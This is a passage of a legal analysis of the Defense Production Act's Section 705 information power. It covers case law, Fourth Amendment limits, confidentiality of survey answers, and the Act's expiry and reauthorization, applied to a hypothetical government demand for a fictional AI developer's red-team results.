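The known court decisions on enforcing Section 705 come mainly from the Korean War, when the Office of Price Stabilization (OPS) checked whether businesses were obeying price ceilings. The most detailed is the Ninth Circuit's *Westside Ford, Inc. v. United States* (1953). In March 1952, OPS agents spent about ten days examining a Seattle car dealer's records and then asked to microfilm them. The dealer refused to allow any further inspection. OPS issued a subpoena the next day, and a district court ordered the dealer to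 let agents inspect and copy the records on its premises, but not microfilm them.

The appeals court upheld that order and rejected almost every objection. The dealer complained that OPS had defined the scope and purpose of its inquiry too broadly. The form an official filled out before the investigation covered nearly every way a dealer could break the price rules for new cars. The court accepted the form because the rules were complex and officials could not know in advance how a dealer might have evaded them. It also held that OPS did not have to show the dealer the form, because the requirement existed to make officials think before using their power. Harrow should therefore ask for BIS's statement of scope and purpose, but may not get it until the case reaches court.

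Another part of the decision could help the government demand a new test. The dealer pointed out that an earlier price law had expressly allowed officials to copy documents, while the DPA did not. The court thought it absurd to let investigators read long columns of figures but not write them down, and it concluded that Section 705 gave the President discretion over "the means of investigation." BIS could cite that phrase against the argument that Congress would have mentioned testing if it had wanted to allow it. But officials copy records they may already see, and the power to inspect would be nearly useless without copying. Making a company run a new test is less necessary, because BIS can learn a lot about an industry without it.

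The case also shows that a judge can narrow an excessive demand. The dealer argued that an overbroad subpoena was void, so the court had nothing valid to enforce. The Ninth Circuit replied that OPS would simply issue a narrower one and return to court. Harrow therefore can't count on one excessive request to defeat the other five, though it might use that request to gain time.

Other businesses fared no better:

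- A Fort Worth meat packer complained of great inconvenience in *Compton*. The judge replied that "neither inconvenience, expense, nor harassment" could defeat the investigation, and he even kept the company's lawyer out of the room. Six months later Congress gave people who receive a Section 705 subpoena the right to a lawyer.
- In *In re Bleichfeld Bag & Burlap Co* (1952), a company in western New York refused to show its sales invoices and argued that OPS could ask other traders. The judge ruled against it three weeks after the demand. He was satisfied that no government agency had the information, which is all the statute requires.
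- In the Ninth Circuit's *Wockner v. United States* (1954), the court enforced an inspection at another Seattle car dealer's premises without a subpoena. It also rejected his claim that opening his books would make him a witness against himself. A company such as Harrow could not make that claim anyway, because only individuals have the privilege against self-incrimination.

These decisions are strong authority for the basic power but weaker authority for an AI survey. OPS was enforcing price rules, and those rules required businesses to keep most of the records it wanted. An industry study does not enforce a rule, and no regulation has required developers to keep red-team transcripts.

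### The silence since then

There is no known prosecution or published court ruling over a refusal to answer a BIS survey. Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, noted a "surprising lack of litigation" under the Act outside its foreign investment reviews, with most of the leading cases dating from the 1950s. Some disputes may have ended after a warning letter or subpoena, so the lack of court records does not prove that every company answered willingly.

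The silence is probably partly due to the questions asked, since few companies would go to court over a form about their suppliers. Still, Baker recounts that when President George H. W. Bush signed the Act's renewal in 1992, he cautioned that using Section 705 in peacetime "would intrude inappropriately" in the lives of people who own and work in businesses. Bush's remark does not limit the statute, but Harrow's lawyers would quote it.

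### What the Fourth Amendment requires

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and it applies to companies. The government does not need a warrant or probable cause to demand business records, however. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court enforced a subpoena for a newspaper's wage records although officials had no evidence that it had broken the law. *Morton Salt* condensed the test into three requirements:

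1. The inquiry is within the agency's authority.
2. The demand is not too indefinite.
3. The information is reasonably relevant.

In *Morton Salt*, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to write detailed reports on how they were obeying an order against price-fixing. The test therefore covers reports that a company has to prepare as well as files it already has. The Court added that an agency could investigate even out of "official curiosity," so the test gives a company little protection once the agency has authority.

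BIS's requests for Harrow's results and its list of tests would easily pass as long as they named the model, the hazards and the dates. A request for "all information about safety" might fail the second requirement. Transcripts raise a question of relevance, but *Westside Ford* shows how easily the government can win on that. The dealer plausibly argued that some of its cost records had nothing to do with the price rules. Without settling the point, the court ordered the dealer to produce the records because the facts might make their relevance clear.

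Harrow would have a good reason to ask the judge for a closer look. A dealer that handed over irrelevant records could still dispute the price rules if OPS later accused it of breaking them. But a survey usually doesn't lead to a later case against the company, so if the judge puts off deciding whether BIS has the authority to ask, Harrow may never get an answer.

The government must also give a company a chance to object before punishing it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotel owners show their guest registers to police on demand or face up to six months in jail. The Court held 5–4 that the city had to let owners who refused seek review from a neutral decision maker before punishing them, and suggested that a subpoena would be enough.

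BIS's subpoena procedure satisfies *Patel* because a judge hears the objections before anyone faces contempt. The criminal penalty for ignoring the survey itself is more doubtful. If the government argued that Harrow could not sue before the deadline but could be prosecuted for missing it, Harrow would have no way to get a ruling without risking prosecution. BIS could avoid this problem by promising in its letter not to seek prosecution until a court has ruled on a subpoena.

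BIS needs to take more care with an inspection than with a request for records. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors could not enter the private areas of a workplace without a warrant if the owner objected. To get a warrant, inspectors needed only a reasonable plan for choosing which businesses to inspect, not evidence of a violation. The Court exempts a few closely regulated industries from the warrant requirement, and in *Patel* it counted four: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. AI development has no comparable history of regulation, so BIS should expect to need Harrow's consent or a judge's approval before testing a model at Harrow's offices.

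### Keeping the answers secret

Section 705(d) forbids officials to publish or disclose information that the President considers confidential or that the company has asked them to protect. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that willfully refuses to answer. BIS's 2015 rule automatically treats every survey response as confidential, and BIS acknowledged that a separate request from the company would probably be redundant. Harrow should make one anyway, because the statute would protect information covered by a request even if a later administration changed the regulation.

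The exception is broad, because BIS's Under Secretary can release an answer if secrecy would harm the national defense. If Harrow's tests showed that its model could take control of a common type of power-grid equipment, the Under Secretary might reasonably decide to warn utilities. Neither Section 705(d) nor BIS's regulation requires officials to tell Harrow first. If Harrow learned of the plan in time, it could sue under the APA, which *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) allows when an agency is about to release a company's information unlawfully.

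It is also unclear whether giving the answers to another federal agency counts as disclosing them. In 1953 Congress expressly barred OPS from sharing its unpublished records with other agencies, with exceptions for congressional committees and the Justice Department. Congress deleted that provision in 1992. The government could argue that the general rule never covered sharing within the government, because otherwise Congress would not have needed a separate rule for OPS. Harrow could reply that Congress was only removing an obsolete reference to an agency that had closed decades earlier. The government's reading seems somewhat stronger, so a developer should ask BIS in writing which agencies will see its answers.

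That matters because other agencies might act on what they read. BIS tells recipients of its current surveys that individual responses will not affect their eligibility for government funding. It would struggle to make a similar promise about AI contracts, since it wanted the answers partly to judge which models suited defense products (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

Journalists and competitors can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but the Bureau of Industry and Security maintains that survey responses are exempt. The Bureau is probably right. FOIA exempts records that another statute protects, and Section 705(d) is a good candidate for such a statute. FOIA also exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this includes information that a company keeps private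 and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. Developers who publish some of their red-team results would lose that protection for the parts they publish.

### Trade secrets

If the government released a developer's trade secrets, it might have to pay compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a pesticide maker had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the Constitution can require compensation when the government discloses them. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on the law in force when it submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, and Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency broke that guarantee. It had no such claim for data submitted after the law changed, because it had accepted the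 new terms in return for permission to sell pesticides.

Harrow's position is stronger than Monsanto's in one way, because Harrow gets no license in return for answering. A federal appeals court relied on a similar difference in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), when it struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit ingredient lists the state could publish. But Section 705(d) protects confidentiality only until national defense requires disclosure, and every recipient can read that exception before answering, so the government would argue that Harrow never had a right to expect more protection.

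A red-team result is a trade secret only if it has commercial value because rivals don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Harrow's method for building realistic hacking tests would probably qualify. The bare fact that its model helped testers design a pathogen might not, since disclosure would hurt Harrow mainly through bad publicity.

*Monsanto* is of little help to a developer resisting the demand itself. A trade secret is harmed when competitors learn it, so officials who keep the answers confidential have not destroyed its value. Even if officials wrongly release the answers, the usual remedy under the case is money, awarded long after competitors have read them.

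## Checking that the power is in force: expiry and reauthorization

A demand that meets every other requirement can still fail if it is made after the power behind it has expired. Congress has never made most of the DPA permanent, and the Act has had four expiry dates since September 2025. The current one is December 11, 2026, and as of December 3 Congress had not extended it. If the Act expires, the President would probably keep the power to demand information for another two years, though some of the means of enforcing a demand would be gone.

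### What expires and what doesn't

The sunset clause is Section 717(a) of the Act, or 50 U.S.C. 4564(a). It ends Titles I, III and VII on a fixed date, apart from four sections that Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists by their U.S. Code numbers. In the Act's own numbering, they are:

- Section 104, which restricts what the President may do under Title I, for example by ruling out wage and price controls unless Congress approves them;
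- Section 707, which protects companies from liability for complying with the Act;
- Section 708, which lets competing companies make defense agreements;
- Section 721, which covers reviews of foreign investment.

Section 705 is not one of them. Neither is Section 702, which defines "national defense," or Section 706, which lets courts order compliance.

Congress has renewed the expiring provisions at least 53 times since 1950, usually in a standalone bill. The Congressional Research Service counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years. The first ran from October 1990 to August 1991 and covered all the fighting in the Gulf War. The other was in the fall of 2025.

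### Four expiry dates in fifteen months

In 2018, Congress used the annual defense policy act to extend the DPA to September 30, 2025. Congress did not renew it in time, and it lapsed for six weeks during a government shutdown. On November 12, 2025, President Trump signed the law that ended the shutdown, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*. Section 130 of that law extended the DPA to January 30, 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Defense Situation Report* (2025) explains. In December, the next defense policy act extended it to September 30, 2026.

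| Law | When the President signed it | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Defense policy act for fiscal year 2019 (P.L. 115-232) | August 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| No law in force | Lapse, October 1 to November 12, 2025 | None |
| Stopgap spending law (P.L. 119-37) | November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Defense policy act for fiscal year 2026 (P.L. 119-60) | December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
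| Stopgap spending law (H.R. 6500) | September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The latest extension of the DPA is easy to miss because it is one sentence in a stopgap spending law, H.R. 6500, which began as a bill on trade with Africa before the Senate replaced its whole text. The Senate passed the new version 90–6 on August 8 and the House agreed to it 370–48 on September 1, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) confirms that Trump signed it the next day. In the Congressional Record (2026), the DPA sentence appears between provisions on a food aid program and fees for chemical regulation. It is Section 2004, which amends Section 717(a) "by striking 'September 30, 2026' and inserting 'December 11, 2026'."

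Trump's October determination on petroleum and the survey of 3D-printing manufacturers that BIS launched in November came after the old expiration date, so both depended on that sentence.

Anyone checking a demand should therefore start with Section 717(a) and then search for any later law that amends it, whatever its title. Secondary sources go out of date quickly. A Congressional Research Service report published in August 2026 gave the expiry date as September 30, 2026, which was correct at the time but out of date three weeks later.

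Section 717(a) ends the powers "on" the expiry date without specifying an hour. A court would probably treat the powers as in force for that whole day, but a cautious official would serve a demand by December 10.

### What Congress has done since September

When Congress returned from its Thanksgiving recess on November 30, government funding was due to run out on the same day as the DPA. The White House had asked for another stopgap law and said it could run through March 31, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. By December 2, negotiators were moving toward a late-March end date, though the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee still preferred September 30, Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits on Iran military action* reported. The main obstacle was a Democratic demand to restrict offensive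 operations against Iran.

On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward passing the stopgap, the defense policy act and other bills as one package. He told reporters the text might come out that weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Until it did, nobody outside the talks could tell whether the package would extend the DPA.

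Congress will probably extend the DPA again. It put the last three extensions into two stopgap laws and a defense policy act, and Thune's package would combine both kinds of law. The Pentagon also has a lot of money at stake, having requested about $30.4 billion for DPA programs in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. But Republicans need Democratic votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require. On the morning of December 3, bettors on Polymarket put the chance of a shutdown by December 12 at 17.5 percent (The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026)). The chance of a DPA lapse is probably similar, although one could happen without the other. When funding for parts of the Department of Homeland Security lapsed from February 14 to April 30, 2026, the DPA stayed in force because Congress had already extended it to September.

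### Why a lapse may not end the information power

Section 705(a) lets the President obtain information while the Act is in effect and for two years afterward. Read alone, it would extend the power until December 2028. But the sunset clause, Section 717(a), ends all but three sections of Title VII, and Section 705 is not one of the three. If that clause controls, the power ends on December 11.

The government's argument is stronger. If Section 705 ended along with everything else, the words giving it two extra years would have no effect, a result courts try to avoid. A specific rule about one power also usually prevails over a general rule about the whole Act. The two provisions are also easy to reconcile, because the sunset clause lists the sections that continue indefinitely, and Congress had no reason to include one that continues for only two years.

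A developer's best reply is that the two years are for winding up programs that ran before the Act expired, so they don't cover a new study of the AI industry begun after expiry. In 1950 the government was about to impose price controls and rationing, and officials would need time after the Act expired to investigate earlier violations. In *Wockner*, the case about a Seattle car dealer, the Ninth Circuit enforced an inspection in 1954, after price controls had ended. The case shows why officials might need records after a program is over, but it doesn't settle the point, because Congress had let only the price title lapse and Section 705 was still in force.

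The text gives this reply only modest support. Congress attached the two years to the whole power, without separating old inquiries from new ones. When it added industry studies in 2003, it described them as part of the authority "under this section," so the same time limit would seem to apply to them. Awkwardly, a court would still have to take the definition of "national defense" from Section 702, which would have expired. But a judge could reasonably assume that Congress wanted the words in Section 705 to keep their meaning for as long as the section lasted.

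The government could also make a more ambitious argument: because four sections of the Act never expire, the Act is always "in effect" and the two years never start to run. A court would probably reject this argument because it would make Section 705 permanent even though Congress left it off the list of permanent sections.

No court is known to have decided whether BIS can start an industry study during a lapse. If the lapse were the only issue, the government might have a 70 to 75 percent chance of winning. In practice, the two-year period would cover any lapse like those of recent decades. Even the long lapse of 1990 and 1991 lasted only ten months, and each extension of the Act also postpones the start of the period.

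### A survey served on December 12

Suppose Congress passes nothing, and BIS serves its letter on Harrow AI, the fictional developer, on Saturday, December 12. Harrow's answers are due 30 days later, on January 11, 2027.

BIS should cite the two-year clause in the letter, because Harrow's lawyers will look up Section 717(a) first. BIS also has to explain the study's purpose while the government can't place new Title I orders or begin new Title III purchases. It could answer that the Pentagon still buys AI systems under ordinary procurement law, and that Congress needs to know the state of the industry before deciding whether to renew the Act. Those answers are reasonable, but the study's link to the DPA would be weaker than it was a day earlier.

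The lapse would affect the rest of the statute unevenly.

| Provision | Position on December 12 | What it means for Harrow |
|---|---|---|
| Section 705, information | Probably continues for two years | It probably has to answer |
| Section 706, court orders to comply | Expired | BIS loses its way around the subpoena |
| Section 707, protection for companies that comply | In force | Answering should not expose it to damages for breaking a confidentiality agreement |
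| Title I, compulsory orders | Expired for new orders | The Pentagon cannot use the DPA to order a new test |
| Title III, purchases and subsidies | Expired for new commitments | The study has fewer decisions to support |

Losing Section 706 could matter a good deal because the government would have to rely on the subpoena power in Section 705, which Commerce may not have for industry studies under the 2012 delegation. A President who wanted to remove that doubt with a new order should sign it before the Act expires.

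Section 705 also contains the criminal penalty for refusing, so the penalty would presumably continue too. But a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a refusal was willful, because an executive whose lawyer had pointed to the expiry date would have an honest reason to think the demand was void.

Harrow would be sensible to write to BIS before the deadline, object to the date, and offer to answer if Congress renews the Act. If Trump signed an extension on December 20, BIS could serve the same letter again that day and get its answers by January 19. Repeating the letter would delay the answers by eight days but remove the argument. BIS may have to wait anyway, because many of the staff who run its surveys could be on furlough if funding runs out at the same time.

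If BIS had instead served the letter on December 10, the government's position would be much stronger, because Harrow's duty to answer would have begun while the Act was in force. Even the narrow view of the two-year period's purpose covers finishing a study already under way.

Some manufacturers could soon be in that position. Newsroom America dates the launch of the 3D-printing survey to November 16. If BIS gave manufacturers the same 30 days it gave chip companies, anyone who received the form that day would have to answer by December 16, five days after the DPA's expiry date. A lapse would not necessarily excuse them from answering.

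### When Congress renews the Act late

A late extension also may not cover the gap after the power expired. In H.R. 6500, Congress expressly covered the gap for federal flood insurance: if the President signed the law after September 30, officials were to apply the new date as if it had been in effect on that day. The sentence on the DPA has no such clause, but it didn't need one because Trump signed the law four weeks early.

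If the next extension comes late and only changes the date in Section 717(a), the government can argue that the clause now reads as though the Act had never lapsed. That argument would probably let BIS continue a survey it began during the gap, but it should not be enough to punish a company for refusing to respond during that time. The Constitution forbids making an act criminal after the fact, so a prosecutor would have to show that the two-year clause had kept the duty to respond in force throughout the gap.

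Title I has no two-year clause, so during a lapse the Pentagon would have to persuade Harrow to sell it a test. Another part of Section 717 lets parties carry out contracts made under the Act before it expired, so an order that Harrow had already accepted would still stand. The military can also place compulsory orders under the Selective Service Act, but that law covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces, and a test is harder to describe as either.

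### The DPA Modernization Act

The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026. Members of a House Financial Services subcommittee introduced it, and the full committee approved it 41–0 on April 15. The Congressional Research Service noted in August that nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

The bill would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. It would also make several changes that bear on AI.

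| Proposed change | Likely effect on a demand for red-team results |
|---|---|
| Five-year extension | The date stops being a problem until late 2031 |
| More emphasis on public health in the definition of "national defense" | Makes results on biological weapons easier to justify |
| Maximum fine of $100,000 for willful refusal | Very little, because contempt of court is a much greater threat to a large developer |
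| Bar on using the power to obtain sensitive personal information | Developers would have to redact some transcripts |
| New conditions on Title I | An order for a new test would need a declared emergency or disaster behind it |
| Subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI | Gives BIS a body that could ask for a study, but no new power over companies |

Adding public health events to the definition would strengthen one of the weaker parts of an AI demand. An agency asking whether a model can help someone make a pathogen could then cover an accident or a lone amateur without relying on the provisions about terrorism and disaster relief. The agency would still have to connect the red-team results to supply.

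Under this change to Title I, the President could require companies to put government orders first only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster he had declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. This would be a substantial change, because the Pentagon's routine priority ratings have nothing to do with emergencies. But it might not be a very strict limit on AI testing. Presidents have repeatedly renewed a 2015 national emergency about foreign cyberattacks, and officials might argue that a hacking test addressed it. They would find it harder to argue that a self-replication test did.

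The bill would also broaden the power of some officials other than the President, including the managers of the DPA's fund and its interagency committee, to "collect information." The Congressional Research Service's main example is information about how federal agencies plan to use the Act. Collecting strategy reports from agencies is internal oversight and would not give the fund's manager a right to a developer's test results.

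### Whether any proposal settles the AI question

None of these changes would expressly allow or forbid a demand for red-team results, and neither would the other bills to amend the Act that the Congressional Research Service described in February. H.R. 3542 would give the chair of the interagency committee more duties. H.R. 4835 and S. 3530 would, in some cases, stop the President from denying aid to companies because they work with fossil fuels. S. 3600 would add housing to the definition of national defense.

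This is a little surprising, given how many Republicans attacked the 2023 order as an abuse of the Act. Trump's revocation of the order probably made a ban seem unnecessary. Members of Congress who want mandatory AI reporting have mostly proposed separate laws, which can cover public safety directly without a link to defense supply.

Congress has extended the DPA three times since BIS sent its AI survey in January 2024 and has never barred such surveys, but a judge shouldn't treat that as strong evidence of approval. The government might argue otherwise, because courts sometimes presume that when Congress renews a law unchanged, it accepts the way officials have been applying it. That presumption is strongest for a settled practice that Congress had reason to consider. BIS had sent one pilot survey, Trump had already revoked the order behind it, and each extension changed a date inside a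 much larger law. A developer would have no stronger an argument in claiming that Congress rejected AI reporting by failing to authorize it.

Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence on whether industry studies may cover the results of security and safety tests on products with defense uses. It settled a question about industry studies the same way in 2003. A drafter who favored reporting would also want to state whether the government can make a company run a test, since that is the hardest dispute and would otherwise remain unresolved.

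### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress by wide margins, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and will take control on January 3, 2027. Unless its supporters can get H.R. 7688 into the year-end package, the bill will expire with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced in the next one, where Democrats will lead the committees that handle it.

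A short extension would therefore give the new majority more influence over the Act. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) notes that a stopgap spending bill lasting to March 31 would let Democrats revisit the final bills and add limits on the administration. If Congress extended the DPA to the same date, Democrats could bargain over its terms as well.

It is hard to predict what Democrats would ask for. They mostly defended Biden's reporting demand and are behind several of the pending AI bills. But they would be writing rules for a President whose Defense Secretary threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, so they might care more about limiting Title I than about strengthening Section 705. The unanimous committee vote in April suggests that a plain renewal would have support from both parties.

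Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. He also decides whether the power is used, since Congress can extend Section 705 without requiring him to question AI developers, and he has preferred voluntary arrangements. Democrats could get around that preference by having Congress order a study, as it did for microelectronics. Such an order would be harder for Trump to veto in a bill that also funded the Pentagon or set its policy for the year.
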